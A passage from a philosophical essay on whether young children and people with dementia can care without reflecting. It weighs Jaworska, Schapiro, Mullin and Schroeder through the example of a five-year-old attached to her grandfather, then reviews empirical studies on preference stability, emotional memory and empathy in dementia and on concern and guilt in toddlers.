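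Mrs Cornel's love for her husband appears at both stages of her life, in her directive, which refers to parting from him in a dignified way, and in her later nights of searching for him. What Rupina values, however, depends on when one asks. A theory of caring can identify what she cared about at sixty and what she cares about now, and a theory of endorsement can identify what she endorsed at sixty, but both need a further principle to settle which stage's values should count. The same question arises for a four-year-old, who has no former values but will probably have very different ones later.

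## Young children: cares that come before reflection

Rupina's doctors could read what she had written when she was well. The parents of a four-year-old have no such record, because she has never been able to step back from her life and say how it should go. If they want to consult someone more reflective, they have to imagine the adult she will probably become. That adult's values depend partly on what the parents decide now, such as which town she grows up in. A surrogate's decisions can't change a patient's former values, though the surrogate may misread them.

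They also expect her to gain the abilities that Rupina is losing, so they have a reason to overrule her that Rupina's carers lack. A strict bedtime may teach a child to look after herself, but nobody would impose one on Rupina for that reason.

### Nora and her grandfather

Suppose Nora is five and lives two streets from her grandfather. She keeps her best drawings for him, finds his glasses when he loses them, and was quiet for a week when he went into hospital. Her parents have found better jobs in a city five hours away. When they tell her about the move, she says she is staying, because Grandad will have nobody to have tea with and can't find his glasses by himself.

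Part of this is attachment in Wonderly's sense, since Nora feels safer with him nearby. But her worry about his tea isn't about her own security, and it belongs to a pattern of feeling and attention that has lasted for years. Even if her love is only "love by analogy", as Kolodny would say, she could still care about him.

Three claims about her care are easily confused: that it is her own, that it gives her parents a reason to act, and that it has authority over what happens. The care could be her own without giving anyone else much reason to act. Even if it gave her parents a strong reason, it wouldn't necessarily entitle her to decide where the family lives.

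The reason Nora's care gives her parents is also different from a reason to relieve her distress. Suppose they know that a puppy would cheer her up within a fortnight and that she would then stop asking about her grandfather. If only her distress counted, the puppy would solve the problem, even though her grandfather would still be having tea alone, which was what worried her. If her care counts too, her parents should ask a neighbour to look in on him and let Nora ring him at teatime. His loneliness would give them a reason to ask the neighbour even if Nora didn't mind about it, but they have more reason because she does, just as you have more reason to ask about a stranger's operation if he is your friend's brother.

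Nora's parents could do all this and still move. Staying behind is her idea of how to look after him, and it isn't very practical. Her parents can reject the idea and still act on her concern for him, much as someone helping a patient with dementia might.

### Moral standing

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entity has moral status if it or its interests matter for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Philosophers who think that moral status comes in degrees call the highest degree full moral status. Jaworska argues in *Caring and Full Moral Standing* that being able to care is enough for full moral status. If she is right, Nora already has it. Jaworska doesn't say that caring is necessary, so newborns may also have full moral status for some other reason.

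Jaworska supports this with intuitions about conflicts between different phases of one person's life. Suppose parents could give their daughter a slightly better career by sending her to a harsh boarding school at five, and the gain to her at forty would be larger than the loss to her at five. Many people would still think the parents were treating the child badly, and they might object less to an equally large trade at the expense of a newborn who didn't yet care about anyone. That would be some evidence that caring changes what others may do to a person for the sake of her later life. The evidence isn't very strong, because it is hard to imagine the two cases without also imagining that the five-year-old suffers more.

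According to Packard, Jaworska also claims that people already think they owe young children moral respect because the children can care. Children's potential to become reflective adults can't fully explain this respect, since nobody thinks that a child with a fatal illness matters less than her healthy sister.

Full moral standing doesn't give Nora authority over the move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* contrasts the will theory of rights, which fits rights to do things, with the interest theory, which fits rights to receive things or be spared them. Critics object that the will theory excludes children because they lack the capacity to choose. On the interest theory, Nora could have a right to have her parents take her bond with her grandfather seriously, even if she has no right to choose where she lives.

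### Choosing from care

Jaworska makes an argument about choices in *Caring, Minimal Autonomy, and the Limits of Liberalism* (2008), which begins with a patient of the surgeon Atul Gawande. Lazaroff was a widower in his early sixties with incurable cancer, and a tumour on his spine was paralysing his legs. An operation might have stopped the paralysis, but he had only a slim chance of surviving it and getting home. He chose the operation. Gawande thought he had chosen badly, because the choice went against Lazaroff's own professed values.

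Jaworska argues that people can act against their values and still act autonomously, if the choice comes from something they care about. She calls this minimal autonomy and thinks such a choice may still deserve the highest level of protection against paternalism. So when a patient acts against his values, a doctor can't conclude from this alone that stopping him wouldn't violate his autonomy. Lazaroff kept talking about the day he would return to work. If his work mattered to him that much, choosing the operation may have expressed this, despite what he had said about how he wanted to die. His doctors would have had to rule that out before overruling him.

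Nora has few professed values to contradict, but her refusal to leave comes from something she cares about. If that is enough to make Lazaroff's choice minimally autonomous, it seems to be enough for hers. But her choice can't have the same protection as his, because then a boy who loves his rabbit could insist on sleeping beside its hutch in January. Lazaroff was an adult whose doctors could explain the odds to him. Strong protection probably depends on abilities like his as well as on caring.

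So Nora's parents may still overrule her under this argument, but they can't justify it by saying that nothing of hers is at stake because she doesn't really know what she wants. They need a better justification, such as that she can't foresee what living apart from them would be like, or that staying would damage other things she cares about. And since they are overruling something that is hers, they should look for other ways to honour it, whereas a parent who refuses a child a third biscuit doesn't normally owe the child a substitute.

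### Schapiro on being "not yet herself"

In *What is a child?* (1999), Tamar Schapiro describes treating someone like a child as treating her "as if her life is not quite her own to lead". Adults find this insulting, so she asks what makes it appropriate for children. Her answer comes from Kant. As PLATO's *What is a child* summarises it, she compares a child to a territory that has no government yet. The child has many motives but no settled character that would let her decide between them and speak for herself. An adult has "pulled herself together" into an agent with a plan of life. Children work towards this partly through play, by trying out being different people.

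In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), Schapiro argues that children lack adults' authority to decide for themselves because they can't yet make choices that are their own, whether good or bad. She points out that adults may refuse life-saving treatment or reading lessons even when this is imprudent, so poor judgement alone can't explain why children lack that authority. She compares childhood to severe depression. If a depressed woman sets out to quit a job she normally likes, a friend who distracts her may not be wronging her, because the woman is not herself. Schapiro suggests that a child is similarly "not yet herself".

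On this view, Nora's opinion has consultative force but not authority. Schapiro's example is a father who lets his two-year-old choose her pyjamas but will step in if she picks a pair too thin for a cold night. If he did the same to his wife, she could rightly object that he was treating her like a child. But Schapiro thinks adults must protect children's interests better than instinct would, help them learn to govern themselves, and as far as possible give principled reasons for restrictions, so telling Nora "Because I say so" would not be enough.

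The comparison with depression fits Nora badly. In *On Becoming an Adult*, Franklin-Hall (2013) asks how any of a child's desires can be alien to her if she has not yet formed an identity. The depressed woman's illness overrides her settled liking for her work, but Nora's concern for her grandfather doesn't override any truer self. Schapiro would say that the alien force is instinct. This is plausible for a child's terror of the dark, but less so for Nora's habit of looking for her grandfather's glasses, which she learned from knowing him. Her concern also makes her put down a toy when he needs help, so it can already oppose an impulse.

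Schapiro has a better reply, which distinguishes producing an action from authoring it. I can hold a coat without owning it, because ownership depends on what I can claim from other people. Similarly, Nora's beliefs and feelings produce her refusal to move, but to author it she would have to claim that it represents her and take responsibility for it. Schapiro thinks children are only partly answerable for their actions. When a six-year-old draws on her father's desk with a marker, he makes her apologise and help repair the damage, but he is disappointed rather than resentful.

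This is a good reason to deny that Nora has the final say. But it doesn't refute Jaworska's claim, because a care can belong to a child like Nora even if she can't yet answer for everything she does because of it.

Franklin-Hall suggests that children find restraint frustrating but not demeaning, because they have no conception of themselves that it could insult. In *Treating like a child* (2020), the philosopher Mark Schroeder reports that his four-year-old son objects to being treated like a child, especially by his sister. One boy's objection is weak evidence, but many children his age insist that they aren't babies, which suggests that they already have some idea of who they are.

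### Adults who haven't pulled themselves together

If adults have authority because their wills are settled, many adults should have less authority. Schroeder mentions technology executives in their forties who are searching for themselves. The PLATO article adds that some children reflect consistently on their own principles. Its writer, who does philosophy with children, doubts that all children lack character or that all adults have it.

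Schapiro could answer that she is justifying a general practice, not each use of it. For example, a teacher may set next week's reading even when a student has a better suggestion. But the student agreed to that arrangement by joining the class, as Schapiro notes, and children never agreed to theirs.

Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, sharpens the difficulty with an example about diet. Two women and two girls eat in a way that threatens their health. One woman and one girl have enough self-control to change after reading a web page, while the other two will change only under mild coercion. If abilities determined whom we may coerce, it would be permissible to coerce the woman and girl with less self-control and wrong to coerce the other two. Many people would instead be willing to coerce both girls and neither woman. Because the example is about self-control, it counts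 more directly against theories based on skill than against Schapiro's. But it also challenges any view that explains the different treatment of children by something they lack, since some adults will lack it too.

In 1999 Schapiro tried to allow for gradual growth by saying that children gain authority over one area of life at a time. Schroeder objects that his children can choose toys for themselves, except when one of them wants a toy because the other has it. Being able to choose independently in some area doesn't guarantee that a child will do so every time. But Schapiro had already revised this part of her view in 2003. She now holds that children's general lack of authorship puts adults in charge, and that adults should then use facts about children's skills to decide which freedoms to grant. This avoids Schroeder's objection, but it also means that there is no area in which Nora is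 entitled to have her decision stand.

Kantians needn't say exactly when a child's will becomes her own. In *Parents and Peers*, Ray (2025) compares the change to grains of sand becoming a heap, which is a real change in kind even though nobody can say exactly when it happens. Ray thinks children learn from their parents to control their impulses by following a rule, but that the rule is still the parents'. In Ray's view, children learn to see themselves as makers of rules by working out rules with equals. If so, a five-year-old arguing with friends about turns on a swing has already begun to do what Schapiro thinks adults do.

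### Mullin's defence of children's autonomy

Amy Mullin starts from children's cares, which Schapiro's theory leaves in the background. Mullin's *Children, Autonomy, and Care* (2007) connects autonomy with what children care about in order to argue that they can be autonomous. On this approach, a child governs herself when she acts on a fairly stable concern and resists impulses that conflict with it. She doesn't need a life plan, and she may need an adult's help.

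Schapiro could object that stability isn't self-government, since a dog that waits by the door every evening is stable too. Mullin's side can reply that Nora does more than wait. If her mother explains that Grandad would be unhappy to see her living apart from her parents, Nora may give up the idea of staying and ask whether he could visit, changing her plan for the sake of what she cares about. This is a modest kind of self-government, but it is hard to attribute to instinct.

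Calling Nora autonomous often makes no practical difference because, as Schapiro might point out, a good parent would notice all this and listen anyway. The two views differ when parents ignore a child like Nora for no good reason. On Schapiro's account they have misused their authority, and on Mullin's they have also interfered with a choice that was at least partly the child's to make.

The move is a poor test of authority because it affects the whole family. Nora's uncle may love her grandfather just as much as she does, and nobody thinks her uncle can veto the move. So suppose the family has moved, and Nora can spend August either with her grandfather or at a day camp where she would meet children from her new school. Both cost the same, and her grandfather would be happy either way. Her parents think the camp would be better for her, but if she were twenty-five, the decision would be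 hers.

Schapiro thinks the parents should listen to Nora and then decide. Mullin, in later work, sets stricter conditions. Parents may overrule a child for her own good only if she lacks the ability or resources to decide well. They must also respect the abilities she has, admit that they could be wrong, and not hold back her growing autonomy. Nora knows what August with her grandfather is like. She doesn't know what it is like to start school among strangers, but her parents could describe it and take her to see the camp. If she still chooses her grandfather, and the worst likely result is a lonely September, they should probably let her spend August with him. In *Circumscribed Autonomy*, Hugh LaFollette (1998) uses the title phrase for such arrangements, in which adults set the limits and a child's choices count within them.

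Nora's care can therefore have some authority when a decision mainly concerns her and depends on things she understands. It would have much less if her grandfather had begun leaving the gas on, because she couldn't judge the danger, even though she would care about him at least as much, and probably more.

### Will she be glad later?

A child's later approval does not support her parents' decision over the alternative if she would have approved of either, though parents who overrule a child often say that she will thank them one day. Suppose Nora at thirty is glad they moved, because she met her closest friends in the city and trained there as a vet. If the family had stayed, she would have had other friends and perhaps other work, and she would probably have been glad of those. Her approval is also weak evidence of what she valued at five, since she may be happy with her life and remember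 nothing about the glasses.

Regret is no better as evidence of what she cared about as a child. If she is sorry at thirty that she saw so little of her grandfather, she may have cared about him all along, or she may have come to value grandparents after having a child of her own. To find out which, one would have to ask what she remembers, not whether she thinks her parents were right. If she remembers lying awake wondering who was finding his glasses, that is evidence that she cared about him then. Her parents had better evidence at the time, because they could watch her.

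Schroeder gives more weight to the person the child later becomes. He holds that parents, through their committed, lasting relationships with their children, help to make them who they are, and so help to determine which choices are truly the children's own. When his seven-year-old daughter proposed writing a book with him, he expected her to forget about it. He kept her at it with later bedtimes and some pressure, and now she presses him to work on it. He also discusses Earl Woods, who coerced his son Tiger into practising golf from a very young age. Schroeder suggests that if Tiger is now proud of that early work, it may have turned out to be his own. A parent who overrides a child is therefore placing "a kind of bet" on who she will become, and may be wrong.

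This rests on Schroeder's view that a person is the best interpretive story to be told about her life as a whole, so that later events help to settle what was really hers earlier. The view fits the book quite well, because his daughter had only a passing fancy at first and the ambition came later. But it has an odd result for Nora, who already cares. If her parents distract her until she forgets her grandfather, the best story of her life may leave him out, and her refusal to move will not have been truly hers. If they take her to see him every month, the refusal may turn out to have been hers after all. This means that the more thoroughly her parents neglect her concern, the less they will have overridden anything that was truly hers. Schroeder does say that parents can wrong a child by taking improper risks with her autonomy or by giving her distorted values. But it would be simpler to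 say that Nora cared about her grandfather at five and later stopped.

Suppose instead that Nora is seriously ill and will not live to be seven. She will never be an adult who approves or regrets anything, and there is no point in preparing her to govern herself. Most parents would still think her wish to be with her grandfather was important, and they would probably give it more weight, since they would no longer have to balance it against her schooling. Schapiro can explain this as protecting Nora's interests, and Jaworska can add that it also respects something of her own, but the approval of a future adult can't explain it.

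If a child will grow up, the adult she becomes has claims on her parents, because she will have to live with the results if they let her teeth decay or don't teach her to read. These are good reasons to overrule a child, though they concern what the adult will need and not what the child values. Franklin-Hall adds that even when two people have the same psychological abilities, it may be right to treat the younger one more paternalistically, because he thinks interference early in a life intrudes less on that life as a whole than interference later on. He is thinking mainly of adolescents and adults. If this also holds for young children and people with dementia, Nora's parents may overrule her about August more readily than Doris's carers may keep her from Debbie, even if Nora and Doris care equally and reason equally well.

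## What studies of dementia and early childhood show

Jaworska's argument depends on there being real people who care about something but can't examine their caring. Evidence that someone cares would be that she has a stable concern for a person or thing, has coherent feelings about it, and makes some effort on its behalf. To support the argument, she would also have to do badly on tests of whether she can think about her own motives.

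Researchers have rarely measured concern and self-knowledge in the same people. Most have studied each in a different group, so the evidence is indirect. No experiment could show that a care is someone's own in the philosophers' sense. A psychologist might establish that a patient worries about her daughter every day and saves her the best chair, but whether the worry is the patient's own would still depend on what internality is.

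### Asking people with dementia what matters to them

The simplest method is to ask patients what is important to them and check whether their answers are consistent. Whitlatch, Feinberg and Tucke (2005), in *Measuring the Values and Preferences for Everyday Care*, developed a list of 24 questions for this purpose. They tested it on a sample of 111, interviewing people with mild to moderate cognitive impairment and the relatives who cared for them. The questions fell into two groups, one about surroundings and social life and the other about personal autonomy. Within each group, a standard measure of consistency ranged from 0.70 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that answers to related questions always went together and random answers would give about zero. The measure would also rise if some patients were more inclined than others to agree with the interviewer.

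Feinberg and Whitlatch had earlier interviewed 51 people twice within a week. The participants scored between 13 and 26 on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory, attention and language on which lower scores mean greater impairment. They gave consistent answers about their preferences and their part in daily decisions. Healthy people might do this by remembering their first answers, but many of these patients probably couldn't, which makes their consistency more informative.

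Most of the longer studies come from nursing homes. *Preferences for everyday living* (Carey, Heid and Van Haitsma, 2018) compared 255 residents with little or no, mild, or moderate impairment. The groups did not differ significantly in how important they rated their everyday preferences, and their ratings did not change significantly over three months. But the researchers used a strict significance threshold (0.001), so they could have missed real differences. Group averages can also stay the same while individuals' ratings move in opposite directions.

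*The change in nursing home residents' preferences over time* tracks individual answers, also from 255 residents over three months. On average, 59% gave a preference exactly the same rating both times, and 82% called it important both times or unimportant both times. Many of the matches in the second figure could be due to chance, because at least 90% of residents rated 16 of the preferences as important. If 90% call something important at each interview, 82% of their answers will match by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Chance would produce fewer matches on less popular preferences, so residents' answers probably did reflect something lasting, but the average doesn't show how much.

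Young adults don't seem to report their preferences more consistently than nursing home residents do. In *The consistency of self-reported preferences for everyday living*, Van Haitsma, Abbott and colleagues (2014) questioned 37 nursing home residents, with an average age of 82, and 50 university students twice within about a week. Across both groups, 66.1% of answers were exactly the same, and the groups did not differ significantly. The residents were not chosen for having dementia, but the comparison is still useful because it shows that changes in a patient's answers can be ordinary. Many students change their answers within a week, much like a patient who says in May that music is very important and in June that it is somewhat important.

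In *The Stability of Nursing Home Residents' Ratings of Importance of Recreation Preferences*, Heid, Abbott and colleagues (2022) found little change in 161 residents' ratings over a year. For 31 of the 34 preferences, fewer than a fifth of residents switched between important and unimportant. The exceptions were being with groups of people, taking part in religious practices and being around animals. People often care deeply about religion and pets, so stable answers about television or card games may not be a good guide to how stable residents' cares are.

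Patients' answers may become less consistent as dementia advances. *Can people with mild to moderate dementia provide reliable answers* reports a reliability of 0.82 (1 would be perfect) over two weeks for patients' ratings of their own quality of life. For moderate to severe dementia, *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline* describes studies of another questionnaire in which reliability fell below 0.6, a common minimum. Some patients have good and bad days, and in dementia with Lewy bodies attention can change dramatically within hours. A patient who gives inconsistent answers on a questionnaire may still be glad to see her grandson every Sunday.

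One alternative is to watch what people do. Bigwood, Staples and Sharp (2026), in *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, describe assessments in which staff set out several items and record which ones a person approaches, picks and goes on using. Because this doesn't depend on words, it avoids the worry that a woman who says she hates to be a burden is only repeating what she has said for fifty years. But it mainly shows what people enjoy. If a patient always picks a doll over a magazine, she may just like holding it. It would be better evidence of caring if she also covered the doll when the room was cold and got upset when somebody dropped it.

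### How well relatives guess

If patients have stable values, the people who will later decide for them should know those values. In *Care Values in Dementia*, 228 people with early dementia or similar symptoms, and the relative or other close person who cared for each of them at home, rated how important various things were to the patient on a scale from 1 to 3. The patients' average MMSE score was 24. On average, the carers' ratings were 0.15 points lower than the patients' for avoiding being a burden and for having a say in who helps, and 0.11 points lower for social activities. For autonomy there was almost no difference.

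These gaps were small but uneven. In about a quarter of the pairs, the carer clearly underestimated how important the values were to the patient. These patients tended to be younger and more impaired, and their relationships with their carers were more strained. In earlier interviews with 266 pairs, carers underestimated the importance of all five values researchers asked about, including autonomy. *Care Values in Dementia* also cites evidence that carers think these values become less important to patients over time, whereas patients' own ratings stay fairly stable.

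This is underestimation only if the patients are right, and people with dementia do misjudge themselves in some ways. In *Awareness of social functioning in people with dementia*, patients rated their own sensitivity to other people at 9.7 on average, while their carers rated it at 8.1. *Dyadic influences on awareness of condition in people with dementia*, based on 1,038 people with mild to moderate dementia and their partners, reports that in most couples the carer listed more everyday difficulties than the patient did. *Neuropsychological correlates of reduced self-awareness of functional competency* describes the same tendency in a small group of people with early Alzheimer's or milder impairment.

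These tests come closest in this research to measuring self-reflection, and patients seem to do poorly on them. But they measure whether people know what they can do, which is different from knowing what they want or whether they approve of wanting it. A man who wrongly thinks he can still manage his bills may be right that he wants to see his friends. Carers also have their own reasons to misjudge what patients want. An exhausted daughter, for example, might prefer to believe that her father no longer minds who washes him.

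Relatives also have trouble predicting patients' decisions about medical treatment. *The effect of a family-centered advance care planning intervention* cites studies that found only low to moderate agreement between family carers' answers and patients' preferences about life-sustaining treatment, even when families had discussed the subject. In some recent studies, people with cognitive impairment were more likely to want such treatment than their carers or people without impairment were. Rupina's wish to live may therefore be fairly common. However, part of the difference could come from misunderstanding, because some patients may not be able to keep the consequences of treatment in mind while they answer.

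### Feelings that outlast the memory of their cause

Caring involves feelings as well as stated preferences, and feelings can survive when memory fails. For *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease* (2014), Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel showed sad and happy film clips to 17 people with probable Alzheimer's and 17 healthy people of similar age and education. According to Videnscenter for Demens' *Robust følelsesmæssig erindring ved Alzheimers sygdom*, ten patients had very mild dementia and seven had mild dementia, and each set of clips lasted 18 minutes. The researchers tested everyone's memory about five minutes later. PsyBlog's *What Alzheimer's Patients Feel After Their Memories Have Vanished* reports that four patients could not recall any facts about the clips, and one didn't remember seeing any clips.

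The patients still felt sad more than 30 minutes after the sad clips, including those with no conscious memory of them. Their happiness also outlasted their memory of the happy clips, though the effect was weaker. According to PsyBlog, the less patients remembered of the sad clips, the longer their sadness lasted. This may be because a person who knows that a film made her sad can tell herself it was only a film.

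Other experiments had similar results. Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event* describes an earlier one by Feinstein and colleagues, in which five patients with severe amnesia from damage to the hippocampus remembered little of the clips, but their feelings lasted for 20 to 30 minutes. Reschke-Hernandez, Belfi and colleagues (2020), in *Hooked on a Feeling*, used music that participants had chosen themselves, and found that the feelings of 20 people with Alzheimer's lasted for up to 20 minutes. All these experiments are small, and the three teams overlap, so independent replications would be useful.

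In *Emotion Processing for Arousal and Neutral Content in Alzheimer's Disease*, Satler, Uribe and colleagues (2010) found that healthy people rated an emotional story differently from a neutral one, but the ratings that 14 people with Alzheimer's gave the two stories did not differ significantly. With so few patients, the study could easily have failed to detect a real difference. Patients who lost track of the plot might also have missed what was sad about it, even if they could still respond to something simpler.

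A mood that lasts half an hour is very different from caring about someone. Someone who cares about her sister feels sad about her in particular, but a patient who is still sad after forgetting a film may not be sad about anything in particular. The experiments do give caregivers a good reason to be kind to people who will not remember the kindness. Tranel and Damasio's finding that a patient kept choosing the friendly member of staff is more relevant to Jaworska's argument, because his feelings stayed attached to a particular person.

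### Catching distress and being concerned

To care about Debbie, Doris also has to respond to how Debbie is doing. In *Heightened emotional contagion in mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease*, Sturm, Yokoyama and colleagues (2013) studied emotional contagion, the automatic tendency to catch other people's feelings, as when one crying baby sets off another. They compared 111 healthy people, 62 people with mild cognitive impairment and 64 with Alzheimer's. People with mild cognitive impairment have lost more memory or other abilities than is normal for their age but can still manage daily life. Emotional contagion was higher in this group than in the healthy group, and highest in the group with Alzheimer's.

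On brain scans, people with higher scores tended to have less tissue in parts of the temporal lobe, mainly on the right, that help to detect emotional signals and inhibit emotion. Patients may therefore catch more distress because they have lost some ability to damp it down.

Franklin-Hall and Jaworska cite this research as evidence that empathy often lasts until very late in Alzheimer's, but it doesn't support so strong a claim. According to Alzforum's *Does Shrinking Temporal Lobe Make AD Patients Overly Sensitive?*, carers or spouses rated the patients by answering questions about their anxiety and unease in tense social situations. A person who becomes anxious when someone else is upset may want to comfort them, but may equally want to leave the room. The patients also weren't in the late stages, since their average MMSE score was 20.7.

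*Social cognition in mild cognitive impairment and dementia* (Shi, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies with 2,409 participants, comparing people with dementia to people with mild cognitive impairment. Those with Alzheimer's were worse at recognising emotions in faces (by 0.70 standard deviations) and at working out what other people think or intend (by 0.74). If scores follow a normal curve, the first gap puts the average person with Alzheimer's below about three quarters of the people with mild cognitive impairment.

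Shi and colleagues conclude that empathy, by contrast, appears intact in Alzheimer's. Only five of the studies measured it, all with questionnaires that someone else filled in about the patient. Three of the five found no significant difference between the groups. At most, this shows that people with Alzheimer's have no less empathy than people with mild cognitive impairment, who may already have lost some. According to *Differences and Similarities in Empathy Deficit and Its Neural Basis*, the ability to understand what others feel seems to start declining at that earlier stage, while the tendency to share their feelings seems to be spared.

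People with Alzheimer's probably keep feeling with others for longer than they keep understanding them. This is mixed evidence for Jaworska's view, because Franklin-Hall and Jaworska accept that someone who had largely lost the ability to represent another person's mind could not love. For example, Doris might still be upset whenever Debbie cries but gradually lose the idea that Debbie has troubles of her own. Her distress would then be less and less about Debbie.

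### When concern fails early

Frontotemporal dementia, which begins in the frontal and temporal lobes, can have almost the opposite effect. Its behavioural variant changes a person's conduct and character, often while her memory is still fairly good. Severe loss of empathy is one of the signs doctors use to diagnose it. Sturm told National Geographic that patients with frontotemporal dementia are "just really oblivious to social cues".

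In the studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed, people with frontotemporal dementia scored 2.09 standard deviations below people with mild cognitive impairment at recognising emotions, and 1.49 below at working out what others think. Both differences are very large, but the first is based on only 37 patients and the second on 34.

Foster, Russell and colleagues (2022) studied a much larger sample of 676 people in *Examining empathy deficits across familial forms of frontotemporal dementia*. Of these, 460 carried one of three mutations that cause the disease, and 216 did not. The questionnaire scored empathic concern separately, which is closer to caring than the personal distress that Sturm's team measured. For all three mutations, carriers with full symptoms scored lower on empathic concern than people without a mutation. Among carriers with only very mild symptoms, those with one of the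 mutations already had slightly lower overall scores.

Primary progressive aphasia, some forms of which are frontotemporal dementias, affects language first. *Empathy in primary progressive aphasia* (2026) reports that patients with two forms of it were at first worse at understanding others' feelings but still shared them. A diagnosis therefore gives relatives only a rough idea of whether the patient still cares about them.

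The contrast is strong evidence that memory and concern can fail separately. A man with the behavioural variant may remember his wife's birthday but be unmoved when she breaks her arm, while Doris doesn't know who her daughter is but still wants her to be happy. The contrast is weaker evidence about reflection, because people with the behavioural variant often have little insight into how they have changed, so we can't assume that they still reflect well and have only stopped caring.

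Fisher, Cousins and colleagues note in *Evaluating the impact of empathy loss on caregiver burden* (2025) that people who care for patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia are more stressed and depressed than other dementia carers. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of patients with Alzheimer's, frontotemporal dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. They asked how far the patient still seemed to be the same person. Relatives saw the greatest change of identity in frontotemporal dementia and the least in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Changes in moral character predicted these judgements best, and memory loss had no measurable effect on them.

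So families seem to judge whether someone with dementia is still the same person more by how she treats others than by what she remembers, as Debbie does with Doris. But Strohminger and Nichols measured relatives' perceptions, which could be wrong. Moral character also includes traits such as honesty, which someone might keep out of habit after she has stopped caring about anyone in particular.

### Concern in infants and toddlers

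A child can't be concerned for someone without some idea that the other person wants things, and infants seem to have the beginnings of this idea. Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?*, describe an experiment in which infants repeatedly watch a person reach for a ball and ignore a toy bear. The toys then swap places. Five-month-olds look longer when the person reaches for the bear in the ball's old place than when she reaches for the ball in its new place. Since infants usually look longer at what surprises them, they seem to have expected her to still want the ball.

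Thomas and colleagues propose that infants who cannot yet talk also understand caregiving as a close, one-sided relationship in which a more capable person helps a less capable one. Even if they are right, an infant who understands that her mother looks after her need not be concerned about her mother.

Evidence that infants prefer helpful characters has become much weaker. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom let infants choose between a puppet that had helped another up a hill and one that had pushed it down. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. In 2025 the ManyBabies collaboration published a replication from 37 laboratories, whose final analysis included 567 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Only 49% chose the helper, about what random choice would produce.

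In *Development of Concern for Others* (1992), Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues had mothers record how their children responded to other people's distress during the second year of life. The children began to comfort, share and help, and they did so more often and in more ways as they grew older. Mothers may overstate their own children's kindness, but experiments have produced similar results.

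The most useful study here is a 2009 one by Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello. Children of 18 and 25 months watched one adult take or destroy another's belongings while the victim showed no emotion, so the children could not have caught distress from her. They still looked more concerned than children who had seen a similar but harmless event, and they helped the victim more afterwards. Nobody seems to have tried a similar test on people with Alzheimer's, though it would help to separate concern from the emotional contagion that Sturm's team measured.

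Toddlers also help with practical problems. In a 2006 experiment by Felix Warneken and Tomasello, an adult dropped things he needed or bumped into a closed cupboard with his arms full. Of 24 children aged 18 months, 22 helped at least once, without reward or praise. They helped much less in matched situations where he had no problem, for example when he had thrown the object down on purpose. In a 2008 experiment, Warneken and Tomasello gave some 20-month-olds a toy as a reward for helping. These children later helped less than children who had received praise or nothing, which suggests that toddlers don't help only for what they get out of it.

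A child might still help because she enjoys joining in. Audun Dahl and colleagues found in 2017 that encouragement and praise made infants of 13 and 14 months help more, so adults may teach some of this behaviour. Robert Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello tested the motive more directly in 2012 by measuring two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal. When an adult needed help, the children's arousal fell about as much if someone else helped him as if they did, and it stayed higher if nobody helped. They apparently wanted him to be helped and didn't mind who did it. Pupil size can't rule out that they also wanted an uncomfortable scene to end.

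All these experiments use strangers and last a few minutes, whereas a care lasts and has a particular object. Ariel Knafo and colleagues followed 409 pairs of twins from 14 to 36 months of age and watched how they reacted when their mother or an examiner pretended to be hurt. Children who showed more concern at one age tended to show more later. They also tended to show it for both adults, which suggests a general disposition to sympathise. This disposition may make it easier for a child to come to care about her grandfather, but it isn't the same as caring about him.

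Experiments with siblings are closer to the case of the four-year-old and her baby brother. In 1984 Robert Stewart and Robert Marvin reported that when mothers left preschool children alone with a younger sibling who became upset, about half the older children tried to comfort the younger one. Those who were better at taking another person's point of view were more likely to try. So when the girl comforts her brother by giving him her blanket, she is doing something ordinary for her age, though many children her age would not do it.

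### Guilt and pride

Guilt and pride pose a harder problem for Jaworska, because they seem to be attitudes towards oneself. In a study published in 2002, Grazyna Kochanska and colleagues observed 106 children at 22, 33 and 45 months. They led each child to believe she had broken something precious, such as a doll rigged to fall apart. Even at 22 months, some children squirmed, looked away or became distressed. A child might react this way because she feels guilty, because she feels sorry for the owner, or because she expects an adult to be angry.

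Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello tried to separate these motives in *The Early Emergence of Guilt-Motivated Prosocial Behavior* (2016). They varied whether the child or someone else caused an accident, and whether it harmed anyone. The 62 two-year-olds did more to repair the damage when someone was harmed, whoever had caused it. The 64 three-year-olds did most when they had caused the harm themselves. Sympathy explains what the younger children did, but the older ones seem to have also felt something about having caused the harm.

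Pride and shame appear at about the same age. In 1992 Michael Lewis, Steven Alessandri and Margaret Sullivan gave three-year-olds easy and difficult tasks. The children showed more pride when they succeeded at difficult tasks than at easy ones, and more shame when they failed at easy tasks than at difficult ones. They were already judging their performance against some standard.

If emotions such as guilt and shame count as reflective endorsement, children can care without reflection only until about age three, and the four-year-old is too old to be an example. But guilt about breaking a doll or shame about pinching a brother may concern only the act, whereas Frankfurt's theory requires an attitude to a desire. The experiments are still evidence against the view that young children never evaluate themselves.

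### When children think about their own desires

Children start talking about what they want at about age two, but they take much longer to learn to reflect on those desires. Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff showed this in 2006 by giving pretzels to children aged three to five. Most children would normally choose pretzels over water, but after eating enough pretzels to make them thirsty, they mostly chose water, even when the experimenter asked what they would like tomorrow. They seem to have had trouble setting aside a present desire to think about a future one.

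Young children are poor at noticing their own thoughts. In experiments published in 1995, John Flavell, Frances Green and Eleanor Flavell asked children to think silently about which room they keep their toothbrush in. Many five-year-olds then said they had not been thinking, or had been thinking about something else. Children of seven and eight did much better. If a five-year-old can't report a thought she had a moment ago, she probably can't examine why she wants to be with her grandfather.

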